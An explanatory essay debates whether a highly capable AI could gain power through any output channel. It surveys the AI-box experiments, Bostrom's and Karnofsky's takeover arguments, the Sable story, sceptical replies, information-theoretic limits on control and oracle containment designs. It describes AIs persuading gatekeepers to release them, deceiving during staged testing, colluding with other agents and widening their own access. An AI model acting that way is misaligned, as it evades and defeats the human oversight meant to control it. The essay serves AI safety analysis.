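# Can a sufficiently capable AI gain power through any output channel?

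## Output channels, capability and power

Every AI system affects the world through some output channel, such as text on a screen, a file, a payment or a command to a machine. Some writers on AI risk hold that a sufficiently capable system could use any useful channel, however modest, to gain wider access and more resources. Sceptics answer that modest channels, delay, cost and human checks limit what a capable system can achieve. The disagreement affects how developers should test, restrict and deploy advanced systems.

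In a very small hypothetical case, a company installs an AI on a computer with no network connection. One employee, a purchasing clerk, types questions, and only she reads the AI's text replies. What, if anything, could the AI come to control?

At first, the AI controls only the words on a clerk's screen. But the clerk acts on some of them when she rewrites a contract clause, chooses a supplier or approves orders up to her limit of, say, 5,000 dollars, so the AI soon influences a few real decisions. If its answers prove good, she will ask more often, colleagues will pass her their own questions, and a manager may consider connecting the system to the order database. Each step depends on a person's decision, which could go the other way. A more capable system might give answers that make people more likely to decide in its favour, and the dispute is mainly about how much more likely.

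Something similar happened at Google in 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer, became convinced that the company's experimental chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and Google put him on leave after he published transcripts of their conversations. Lemoine also said that the chatbot had asked him to find it an attorney and that he had only made the introduction, as Lodewick (2022) reported in *Google’s suspended AI engineer corrects the record*. He said the lawyer soon withdrew because major firms had threatened him and he feared disbarment, according to Christian's *Google Engineer Says Lawyer Hired by “Sentient” AI Has Been “Scared Off” the Case*. Google later fired Lemoine (Fortune, 2023). By this account, LaMDA reached an outside lawyer through text and a single employee, but got no further. Both the request and the lawyer's withdrawal rest on Lemoine's word, and nothing indicates that LaMDA was choosing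 its words to obtain legal help, so the episode illustrates a possible route to outside help but is poor evidence of capability.

### Channel, capability, access and power

An *output channel* is any route by which an AI's outputs affect the world. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, include software tools, communication interfaces, organisational workflows and humans who act on what the system produces. A text-only system therefore has an output channel if a human acts on its text, even if its makers have disconnected it from every other system. One example is an *oracle*, which Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, define as an AI that can affect its surroundings only by answering questions over a single output channel. In the most extreme version, it can answer only yes or no. An earlier paper, *Thinking inside the box*, defines an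 oracle in nearly the same way and warns that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges.

*Capability* is how well a system can choose outputs that achieve a given result, regardless of what its operators permit it to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a related philosophical definition, that a system has the capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) uses the word more broadly, to mean the actions a system can carry out with the tools and resources it has. On this definition, connecting a chatbot to an email account gives it a new capability, while on the narrower one it only gives the chatbot more access. If capability already includes tools, a "sufficiently capable" AI has wide access by definition, and the question of whether capability can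 produce access doesn't arise.

*Access* means the permissions, tools and contacts that people have granted to a system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) divides the technical part of access into affordances and permissions. Affordances are the resources and opportunities that the environment offers, such as a working connection to a social media site. Permissions are authorisations to use them. A system may be able to reach the site and read posts but lack permission to publish, or it may have permission to publish but no connection. The definition includes contacts because a person can act on a system's advice in ways that the system's tools do not allow.

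*Power* is the ability to change one's surroundings, including through people, money, machines and legal rights. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute defines it in almost the same words. The essay treats AI as a "normal technology" comparable to electricity or the internet, and argues that power, not intelligence, is what matters in judging AI's effects. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) counts resources, information and staying in operation as ways for an agent to have or increase power.

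Two amounts of power cannot always be compared, however. In Tarsney's model, an agent at any moment has a set of available lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. If set *A* contains every lottery in set *B* and others, then *A* serves any goal at least as well as *B* does. If each set contains a lottery that the other lacks, the better set may depend on what the agent wants, and Tarsney proves that no general notion of power of the kind he studies can rank all such pairs. Control of a bank account and control of a newspaper's front page may be one such pair. So the claim that an AI has gained power is clearest when the system keeps its old options and adds new ones. It is less clear in cases of *conversion*, where the system exchanges one kind of influence for another (such as attention for money, or money for labour) and may lose some options as it gains others.

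Human examples show that capability, access and power don't always go together. A brilliant strategist in solitary confinement who is allowed to send one letter a month has great capability, almost no access and, for the moment, almost no power. A mediocre heir to a shipping company has little capability, yet banks, crews and courts act on his signature. If a clever secretary drafts everything the heir signs, he keeps the formal authority (the right to decide), but the secretary gains much of the real authority (effective control over the decisions). *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) puts many existing AI systems in roughly the secretary's position. They screen job applicants, score financial risks and recommend treatments, and so shape the choices of the people who formally make the final decision.

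Sienicki and Sienicki observe that identical models can carry different risks, because one copy may run in an isolated test environment while another talks to users, calls tools and contributes to consequential decisions.

*Friction* means the delays, costs, identity checks and failures that slow or stop conversion. For example, the clerk may be on holiday, a bank may ask for a passport, or a lawyer may get scared. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives friction a large role and draws on the history of electrification. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric dynamos had little effect on productivity statistics, and the gains came only after owners redesigned their factories around production lines. As a recent parallel, the essay cites a study which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up only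 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours.

Engineers and regulators also add friction on purpose. Circuit breakers halt an automated operation when it crosses a preset threshold, and the principle of least privilege gives each actor only the access its task requires. The historical figures measure how slowly whole organisations change their habits, so they are weaker evidence about a system that needs to win over one particular person.

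### Four meanings of "narrow"

Someone who proposes a narrow channel as a safeguard may have any of four things in mind:

- The channel carries few bits per message, a bit being the information in a single yes-or-no choice.
- It has few recipients.
- Its recipients have little authority, so that even their full compliance would move little.
- The system gets no feedback on results and cannot learn which of its outputs worked.

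A channel can be narrow in one of these ways and wide in another. When a head of state asks an AI whether to mobilise the army, the reply may be a single bit sent to one person, but it may start a war. A printed newspaper column carries a lot of content to many readers, but its author may hear nothing back.

How recipients use an output can also matter more than its length. A commenter in the forum thread *How (and why) would an AI develop a desire to escape* compares two systems. One is a map service that can only send a driver to one of two restaurants, and the commenter thinks it impossible to change the world through that channel. The other designs a circuit for other people to build into a robot.

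The table below ranks five channels from 1 (narrowest) to 5 (widest), with equals signs for ties. The ranks are rough judgements about typical deployments, and they depend on four assumptions. Only the purchasing clerk reads the yes/no answers and the single-user chat. She does not report results back to the yes/no system. The spending account holds a few hundred dollars, and the billion-user service learns from its conversation logs.

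| Channel | Content per message | Number of recipients | Authority of recipients | Feedback on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answer | 1 | 1= | 1= | 1 |
| Chat with one user | 3= | 1= | 1= | 4 |
| Small spending account | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Code that others run | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Chat with a billion users | 3= | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A payment names a payee and an amount, which is more than one bit of information but much less than a page of text. It also gives a seller a reason to act, but only up to the account's balance. Code runs with whatever permissions its operator has given it, and no one has to be persuaded further once it is running, but the system that wrote it may never learn what happened. The mass chat service ranks highest for authority because its billion users include ministers, bank managers and network administrators, although the typical user has little authority and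 one could argue for ranking code first instead. The service's rank for feedback depends on the learning assumption. If each conversation stands alone, it ranks no higher than the chat with the clerk.

The yes/no answer is the only channel that is narrowest, or tied for narrowest, in every column. The chat with the clerk is narrow in the number and authority of its recipients, but she may tell the system each day what came of the previous day's advice. Replacing her with the finance director would change only the authority column, but it might raise the stakes more than adding ten clerks to the conversation would. Content per message is also a poor guide to throughput, the amount a channel carries per unit of time, because a system that answers a thousand yes/no questions a day sends a good deal of information in a month.

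### Why the question matters

If an AI's access determines how dangerous it is, developers can safely study a very capable system as long as they keep its output channel narrow. The Cloud Security Alliance takes this view in its scale of autonomy levels. It rates the risk as minimal at the lowest level, where a chatbot answers questions and people perform every action, because the AI has no means of acting. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* takes a compatible position, treating an agent's autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from its capability.

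If capability determines how dangerous an AI is, the danger begins before anyone grants it wide access, perhaps in the first conversation. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an AI perfectly sealed except for its answers can still affect the world through them, and that a sufficiently knowledgeable and skilled one could plausibly trick or convince its controllers into giving it more control. A laboratory that tests such a system through a chat window would then already be running the risk it hoped to postpone.

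The Knight First Amendment Institute essay frames the disagreement around two steps: rising capability leads to power, and power leads to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they focus on alignment, the effort to keep powerful systems from acting against human interests. The essay argues instead that capability will probably keep rising but that society should prevent it from becoming power.

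Stix and colleagues take an intermediate position. They recommend controlling deployment context, affordances and permissions because, they argue, researchers have not agreed which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or at what threshold, but officials can already restrict access. They also advise deployers to plan for the possibility that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access. They expect economic and strategic pressure to widen access in the longer run anyway.

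*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes the pressure inside AI companies to give their systems more access. A system that does research needs computing power, analysis software and the internet, and a company that grants more of these with fewer restrictions may gain a significant competitive advantage. This complicates any test of the any-channel argument, the claim that a sufficiently capable AI can turn any useful output channel into growing power. When a system's access grows, the system's outputs may have caused it, or its managers may have wanted more work from it. Only the first supports the argument, but both matter to a company deciding what to connect, because either may loosen the restrictions set at deployment.

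The any-channel argument concerns what an AI could bring about through a given channel if its outputs aimed at power. Whether an AI would seek power is a separate question. Tarsney finds at least an element of truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the idea may have limited value for predicting behaviour, except in agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

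Most AI systems in 2026 already have wide output channels. *CrabOS* (2026) proposes to widen them further by letting an AI call a computer's functions through the same audited entry point that people use, instead of a fixed list of prepared tools. The case of an AI with a narrow channel is therefore useful for testing whether a sufficiently capable AI could in principle gain power through any channel, and as a guide to deployments that people still restrict on purpose.

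## The argument, its premises and the sceptical reply

The argument that a sufficiently capable AI could gain power through any output channel began as a claim about a text terminal. In 2002 Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, published a dialogue in which one speaker proposes sealing an AI in hardware that lets it communicate only with its programmers, over a single line. The other speaker replies that a mind faster and better than ours could probably "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal".

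Yudkowsky tried to make this plausible by playing the AI himself. In two private online chats that year, each at least two hours long, he tried to persuade another person to release him, agreeing to pay 10 dollars if he failed in the first game and 20 in the second. Both players let him out. Outsiders do not know how, because the players kept the conversations secret, and Yudkowsky calls the results strictly anecdotal evidence. The rules he wrote down afterwards matter more to the argument than the results. They give a single gatekeeper both the power and the right to free the AI, and they exclude committees and real bribes. The game therefore isolates persuasion, but it rests on the assumptions that the gatekeeper controls what is at stake and that the gatekeeper's consent takes effect at once.

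*That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky's 2008 story, puts humans in the AI's place. Stars begin to flicker at one bit per second, and a civilisation with an average IQ of 140 gradually works out that it lives in a simulation run by slow, rather dim aliens. Once the aliens explain how to signal back, the humans study their keepers' psychology, persuade them to grant internet access and gain influence over the aliens' physical world. This takes three alien days, or half a billion human years, so the humans think about 60 billion times faster than their keepers. Yudkowsky is arguing against the idea that a finite amount of data restricts a mind to modest conclusions. He accepts that there is a limit, since one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, but points out that it may be very high. However, the flickering stars are an incoming channel, and the keepers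 widen the outgoing channel because the plot requires it, so the story mainly supports a claim about learning from little data.

Yudkowsky (2008) describes the next stage, from a foothold to large-scale influence, in a chapter for an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophic risks. He compares it to breaking into a computer by combining several weak flaws, where an intruder who finds one path closed tries another. He adds that his scenario is only one he thought of, and that a smarter mind might find a better one. Other versions of the argument include the same point, so nobody can refute the argument by blocking one particular route. This also makes the argument hard to test.

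These texts draw on a broader view of history. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded, treats intelligence as the single "trick" that cured smallpox, built aeroplanes and put footprints on the Moon.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more systematic in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists six abilities that would help an AI take control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and earning money. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, he counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI with all six superpowers could prevail, but it is harder to say whether a system could reach that level while people still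 restricted it to a narrow channel, especially because hacking and earning money both require some access to networks or markets.

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argued without assuming superpowers that AIs no cleverer than skilled humans could win through sheer numbers. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, return to an AI that thinks far better than people do. The book includes a story about an AI named Sable that gets past its safeguards and eventually takes over the world. Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that hundreds of companies adopt Sable uncritically as soon as its training ends. By then Sable can also solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, though skill at proofs is little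 evidence of skill at winning access.

The channel these texts give the AI widened a good deal between 2002 and 2025. In the early dialogue, the AI has one reader and a text terminal. Karnofsky gives it the internet, and Sable starts out inside hundreds of firms. The later texts mostly argue that AIs will gain power through the channels people will give them anyway, which is easier to defend than the claim that an AI could gain power through a text terminal.

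### The five premises

Put together, these texts yield an argument with five premises:

1. Influence: a useful channel changes what someone does.
2. Resources: some of the people it reaches control money, machines, information or permissions.
3. Choice: a sufficiently capable system can choose outputs that bring it net gains, after subtracting losses such as suspicion or a withdrawn permission.
4. Conversion: the system can turn those gains into wider channels.
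5. Speed: the process compounds faster than people detect and reverse it.

The influence premise is true almost by definition, because an output that never changes anyone's conduct is of no use. MIRI concedes that people could make a superhuman AI harmless by burying it deep underground with no network connection and no human contact, but adds that such an AI would be useless. So the argument doesn't cover an AI with no channel at all. But the concession leaves open how danger varies with usefulness in less extreme cases. A system that reads mathematical proofs and answers only "valid" or "invalid" could be very useful to mathematicians, and it is hard to see what power they would hand over to it as a result.

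The purchasing clerk from the earlier example satisfies the resources premise in a small way, since she can approve orders up to 5,000 dollars. It is less clear whether she satisfies the choice premise, because good advice about paper suppliers changes her decisions every week but may gain the AI nothing. The AI gains only if its advice brings it more questions, more trust or more permissions. Even if the clerk comes to trust the AI, conversion can fail, because she may have no authority to issue a database password.

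To illustrate the speed premise with invented numbers, suppose a system's access grows by 10% each round, with a 5% chance each round that people notice and take all of it away. After 50 rounds, a system that has escaped notice has about 117 times its original access, but only about 8% of systems get that far. The average across all systems, including those that were caught, is about nine times the starting level. If the chance of discovery is 10% per round instead, the average falls to about 60% of the starting level. A modest improvement in detection can therefore determine whether average access grows or shrinks. The average can also rise while most attempts fail, and a high failure rate is little reassurance if one success would be catastrophic.

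MIRI answers that a superhuman AI could prepare many approaches at once and would need only one to work. Of a hundred independent attempts at the lower discovery rate, about eight would last 50 rounds. The attempts would probably not be independent, though, because a bank that finds one forged account starts looking for others. MIRI also warns that people underestimate exponential growth. Starting from a single copy, 33 doublings produce more copies than there are people alive.

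A sceptic has to break only one of the five premises, but has to break it for every route that the system might take.

### Better thinking or more copies

Two advantages could make the premises true. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and MIRI defend the quality version of the argument, in which the AI thinks so much better than people that it finds outputs nobody would have anticipated. In Karnofsky's numbers version, each AI has roughly human skill, but there are a huge number of them.

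MIRI's minimum for the quality version is a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal human speed. Each week would bring about two hundred years of scientific work. Such a system behind the clerk's terminal would have more than a year to consider its next sentence while she took an hour for lunch, but it would learn nothing new about her until she came back. MIRI acknowledges that technology has this kind of bottleneck, since a car that goes a hundred times faster does not get the shopping done a hundred times faster. It replies that a fast mind can plan as the designers of space probes do, with careful thought, cheap simulations and few real tests. It is doubtful that this method carries over from machinery to a particular person's decisions, since nobody has a simulation of the clerk as good as engineers' models of a spacecraft.

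Building on a report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky supposes that developers train the first human-level system around 2036 with about 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The same computing power could then run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years, or several hundred million copies for a year each. That many copies would be more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google and equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money, rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the same machines. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He considers only whether AIs could succeed at this, not whether they would try.

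The two versions support the premises in different ways:

| Premise | Quality version | Numbers version |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | One reader may be enough | Copies reach many people over the internet |
| Resources | The AI works through whomever it can reach | Some of the many contacts hold money or servers |
| Choice | Outputs that no human would have devised | Outputs that a skilled professional could devise |
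| Conversion | Routes that people have overlooked | Ordinary earning, hiring and renting, plus known security flaws |
| Speed | Thought much faster than human responses | Rapid growth in the number of copies |

Both versions need all five premises. The quality version depends mostly on choice. The numbers version depends much less on choice and more on conversion and speed, and it also assumes internet access and large numbers of copies. It therefore doesn't cover a very narrow channel. If several hundred million copies sat behind the clerk's terminal, they would all share one clerk, who would read no faster than before. They could work together to improve a single reply, but the argument would then depend on the reply's quality rather than the number of copies.

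Karnofsky considers a world in which people run only a few AIs. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's image of dry tinder awaiting a spark, because anyone who can buy or rent enough computing power can create many more AIs. A single system might break into some servers, copy itself and recruit human allies who rent more machines. The argument therefore doesn't have to assume many AIs at the start, but the system still has to reach the servers.

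### Two readings of "any channel"

The phrase "a sufficiently capable AI could gain power through any useful channel" has two readings, which differ in the order of "every" and "some":

- Channel by channel: for every useful channel, some level of capability is enough.
- Single level: some attainable level of capability is enough for every useful channel.

Suppose that gaining power through a mass chat service requires a capability of 10 on some scale, that doing so through the clerk's terminal requires 40, and that doing so through a yes/no answer to one careful reader requires 1,000. Suppose also that no system anyone can build will exceed 100. The channel-by-channel reading is then true, because for each channel there is a level of capability that would be enough. The single-level reading is false, because no system anyone can build could gain power through the yes/no channel.

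If there were only a few kinds of channel, and more capability never hurt, the highest level that any of them requires would be enough for all of them, and the two readings would differ only over whether that level is attainable. If channels can get narrower without end, and the required level rises without limit as they do, no single level is enough. The single-level reading therefore needs two things that the channel-by-channel reading doesn't: a maximum level of capability that even the narrowest useful channel requires, and a reason to think that real systems will reach that level.

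Only the single-level reading implies that narrowing a channel is ultimately futile. On the channel-by-channel reading, a developer who replaces free text with yes/no answers may raise the capability at which the system becomes dangerous, perhaps beyond anything the laboratory can build. The example's scale is arbitrary, and nobody has measured these thresholds. Yudkowsky's 2002 claim concerns one channel, a text terminal with a human reader, and does not establish either general reading. MIRI argues from a still weaker claim, that companies build AI to have a radical effect on the world and so give it the access to have one. This could be true even if a yes/no channel were perfectly safe.

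### The reply from Narayanan and Kapoor

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest sceptical reply in "AI as Normal Technology", their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want people to intervene at the first step in the progression from capability to power to loss of control, so that even very capable systems never acquire enough power to cause a catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this is feasible partly because they attribute human power to knowledge and tools more than to biology. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. AI is one of those tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor compare an AI with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI alone is more intelligent. They make an exception for tasks such as chess, where speed matters so much that the human partner can hardly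 do better than defer to the machine. They argue that such tasks are rare in the real world, and that engineers handle them with narrow automated tools while people keep control of the whole system, as in a nuclear reactor. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, the choice premise fails for many of the outputs that would matter most.

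Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations widen a system's access in stages, and that a system has to perform reliably in less critical settings before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it long before it ran anything important.

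For detection and reversal, they prefer audits, live monitoring, reversible actions, systems that default to a safe state when they fail, and simpler AI systems that oversee more capable ones. Financial controls and safety rules add further layers. They don't rely on a human approving every action, because they expect such review to decay into rubber-stamping or lose out to a less safe competitor. They expect companies to want most of these safeguards anyway, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo, with its reputation for caution, did better than Cruise and Uber.

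Kraus makes a similar case against the story of Sable. He argues that intelligence is not the same as power and that people could strengthen each obstacle Sable overcomes, for instance by tightening security at AI companies and biological laboratories. He adds that there may be billions of other competent AI agents by the time a superintelligence appears, and that some of them could help resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to steer those agents well enough to keep them on humanity's side, so the agents might collude. Kraus answers that imperfect alignment may be enough to prevent widespread collusion.

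There is also a good answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, which is that a trustworthy system and a deceptive one would both behave well in the early tests, so the staged path to access mainly removes clumsy systems. MIRI remarks that even fairly unintelligent people can act nicely until they have an opportunity to seize power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that defenders also have AI tools and can examine a system's internals. The dispute then depends on whether people can recognise a well-behaved system with bad aims. The history of ordinary technology offers little guidance on that, because machines such as dynamos don't behave differently when they are inspected.

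The comparison with people who use AI has a related weakness. If the AI under suspicion is also the one helping the humans, they cannot count its abilities as their own and need a separate system that they have better reason to trust. And although technology explains much of human power, people had to invent it, which is MIRI's point in its essay on intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that invention also takes experiments, and that many of the most valuable ones involve people and organisations, so their social costs strictly limit how fast they can be done.

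They also limit their claims by excluding military AI and by describing a world with advanced AI but without "superintelligence", a notion they consider incoherent as people usually define it. Against the quality version, they mainly deny that such a system will exist, and they don't show that audits and financial controls would contain one that did. Their reply is more persuasive against the numbers version, in which AIs of ordinary skill have to open accounts, sign contracts and rent servers in places that already check human applicants. Karnofsky would answer that a large enough population can find the places with weak checks. The reply is weakest where one official can act alone on an AI's advice, because a bad decision may take effect before any audit begins.

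### Which evidence tests which premise

Experiments test the influence premise when they measure what people believe or do after talking to an AI. They bear on choice only when participants give something up by complying and their compliance benefits the system or its stated goal. Recorded cases of people acting on a chatbot's words show that influence can happen outside the laboratory, but they can't show how often without a count of the conversations that led to nothing.

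Theory can set limits on choice before anyone runs an experiment. Information theory limits how finely a few bits can steer events, and economic models of advice show how far listeners should follow an adviser whose motives they suspect. Studies of forecasting test whether a system could foresee the later effects of its outputs well enough to benefit from them. The quality version depends heavily on such foresight for any plan with many steps.

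People who have run organisations from prison are evidence about resources and conversion, but at human levels of skill and often with allies they already knew. Trials in which AI systems trade, write code or hire workers test conversion more directly, provided the researchers account for the access the systems started with. Rules that require several people to approve an action affect resources, because any one contact can release less, and speed, because others have time to object.

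No experiment can safely test the whole speed premise at the scale that worries MIRI. The nearest substitute is to measure separately how quickly a system's access grows in a controlled setting and how long people take to notice and undo that growth.

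## How much control a few bits of output can carry

One bit distinguishes two alternatives, two bits distinguish four, three distinguish eight, and *n* bits distinguish 2ⁿ.

Suppose the purchasing clerk's employer limits the AI to six fixed replies ("yes", "no", "probably", "probably not", "don't know" and "ask a colleague") and lets her ask it ten questions a day. The AI can then produce 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 different sequences of replies a day, so its replies can carry up to about 26 bits (10 × log₂ 6 ≈ 25.8). That is enough to pick out any one resident of Italy, provided the clerk already has a numbered list of residents. It is far too little for a one-page letter of 3,000 characters, which takes up 24,000 bits in ordinary storage and a few thousand even after good compression.

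These 26 bits are a maximum. If the answer to the clerk's yes/no questions is "yes" 95% of the time, each reply carries only about 0.29 bits on average. The maximum also holds only if nothing but the choice of reply varies, so a designer has to standardise the timing and format of the replies too.

### Limits on steering

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), worked out how a small set of actions restricts control. Imagine a wall clock that is wrong by an unknown whole number of hours, from 0 to 11. A repairer can see the dial and knows the right time, but she may move the hour hand forward only by 0, 3, 6 or 9 hours. She can always bring the clock to within two hours of the right time, but she cannot always make it exactly right. Twelve possible errors divided by four possible actions leave at least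 three possible results. Ashby's *law of requisite variety* gives the general rule:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Here V, the variety, is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. For the clock, 3.58 − 2 = 1.58 bits of variety remain. A smarter repairer would do no better, which is why the law matters to an argument about very capable systems.

However, the law assumes that a given response leads to different outcomes after different disturbances. If the clock had a button that reset it to the right time, the repairer would need only one action and would not have to look at the clock first. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet still finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment. A person who receives an AI's answer can be rather like the reset button,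 because "reorder the paper" works whether the shelf is half empty or bare.

The law limits a controller by the variety of its actions. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, derived a limit from what the controller knows. They measure uncertainty about a system by its entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify the system's state, and they prove that

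ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

The left side is how much a controller can reduce the system's entropy if it observes the system before acting. ΔH_open is the most it could reduce the entropy without observing, and I(X;C) is the number of bits it has learned about the system's state. Each bit learned therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

In the simplest example, a system is in state 0 or 1, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely, a controller that acts without observing the state leaves the uncertainty at one bit. If it observes the state first, it gets one bit of information and can put the system in either state. Chaotic systems need continual observation. If uncertainty about the state doubles at every step, the controller needs at least one bit of information per step to keep the uncertainty from growing.

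*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) restates the theorem as a limit on a single step of control, so a controller that keeps observing can keep reducing uncertainty. Ashby's law limits how finely the AI behind the clerk's terminal can steer with six replies, and the Touchette-Lloyd bound limits how well it can use what it knows about her company to choose among them.

Shovelain and Mckernon, in *Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences*, propose to contain an AI by restricting what it can learn. If even the easiest escape requires a certain amount of information about the outside world, an AI whose training and sensors together have given it less than that cannot escape, however intelligent it is. This is close to true by definition, but nobody knows how much information an escape requires, and a language model trained on much of the internet starts with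 a great deal of information about people.

They also discuss an objection from the researcher John Wentworth, who had conjectured that observing *N* more bits lets a system do at most *N* more bits of steering. The conjecture fails when, for example, a 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million bits. A sender who has to guess the password has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of getting through and so delivers about a billionth of a bit on average, while one who knows it delivers the full million. This does not contradict Touchette and Lloyd, because they measure how far a controller can reduce uncertainty about the outcome, and without the password it is already almost certain that nothing will arrive. Wentworth instead measures how many outcomes the sender can choose between.

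Shovelain and Mckernon reply that a password helps only if the AI can follow up on it, which their confinement is meant to prevent. The reply is only partly convincing, because the AI that sends the password may also send the million bits, using the wider channel that the password opens. This is a small example of the conversion premise in the any-channel argument, so a limit on the first channel does not limit a second one that the first helps to open.

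### Bits and stakes

Suppose the board of a carmaker asks an AI whether to buy a rival for 40 billion dollars. The answer is one bit. It can be so short because other people have done nearly all the work: bankers have arranged the loans, lawyers have drafted the contract, and thousands of employees are ready to combine the two firms. The board supplies the resources and carries out the consequences. A count of bits records how many alternatives an answer separates, but not how much they differ in value. (Why the directors would follow an adviser whose motives they doubt is a separate problem, which economists have modelled.)

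Now suppose the board asks for the complete design of a new kind of battery factory, and the AI returns a 20-megabyte file, or 160 million bits. Nobody at the company could have produced this design, and it may contain thousands of decisions that none of its readers would recognise as decisions. In the merger, the directors understood both alternatives, so a bad answer could at worst lead them to choose the worse of two plans they had already examined.

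A very narrow channel does protect against this second danger, because no AI, however intelligent, can fit a detailed and unfamiliar plan into 26 bits. The AI could use a short message to point to a plan that the reader already has or can look up, but then somebody else wrote the plan and other people can read it.

Limiting an AI to yes-or-no answers offers much less protection against a biased answer to an important question. It may even make bias harder to detect, because a bare "yes" comes without reasons to check. Suppose an honest adviser would be right about 90% of acquisitions and a slanted one is right about 85%. A company's board would need to score roughly 250 answers to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That would take 125 years at two acquisitions a year.

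The number of bits an AI can output is also an uncertain guide to how persuasive it can be. In one of the persuasion experiments, researchers directly tested the effect of cutting an AI's throughput.

### Oracles with short answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed a *low-bandwidth oracle* under deliberately pessimistic assumptions: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, its overriding goal is to escape, and at least one possible output would eventually get it released. The oracle must choose from a list of permitted answers that excludes any such output. To draw up the list, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that a single yes or no would free the oracle.

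An oracle that can only choose from a fixed list of answers can still be useful. For example, the operators can ask which of *N* companies' shares will do best over the next week and reward the oracle with (*N* − *r*)/(*N* − 1), where *r* is the rank of the share it chose, so the reward ranges from 1 for the best share to 0 for the worst. For questions without an obvious right answer, such as which research project to fund, the operators could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

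The design has a gap, because release is the only outcome its safety test counts as a failure. If an oracle's "yes" led a government into a war but the oracle stayed in its box, the test would not count that as a failure. Armstrong and O'Rourke do address one way an answer can change events. They advise against questions where giving an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely. For example, investors who hear that a share will rise may buy it and make the prediction come true.

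Their second design, the *counterfactual oracle*, removes the oracle's reason to influence events instead of shortening its answers. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle earns nothing when people read the answer, so its best policy is to predict what would happen if nobody read it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a diagram of causes and incentives to confirm that the actual state of the world no longer affects the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to change it.

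Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a prediction, a company earned 70% of what it would have earned anyway plus 60% of the figure predicted. A company that would have earned 6 and received a prediction of 6 earned 7.8. The network learned to predict the undisturbed profits almost perfectly, so its published predictions did not match the actual profits, as the design intends. If the operators had rewarded it for matching profits after publication, its best prediction would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, and publishing that prediction would have raised the company's profit by 75%.

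A counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length, but it works only for questions that an automatic system can score later, and only if the oracle cannot tamper with the scoring. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) changes the design so that the hidden answers occur only in the imaginary world the oracle plans in. It also notes that an oracle with more ways to word a prediction is more likely to find one that fulfils itself.

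### Usefulness and risk

Critics of narrow channels reply that usefulness and risk rise together at each step from a yes/no answer to a paragraph, a conversation, and control of a machine. Someone will always want to take the next step, and a competitor may already have taken it. *Controlling the amount of logical information available to an agent* aims for a system that can work out a cure for cancer but cannot manipulate its operators into accepting a worthless substitute. It proposes restricting what the system can learn about the operators while leaving it free to study the disease.

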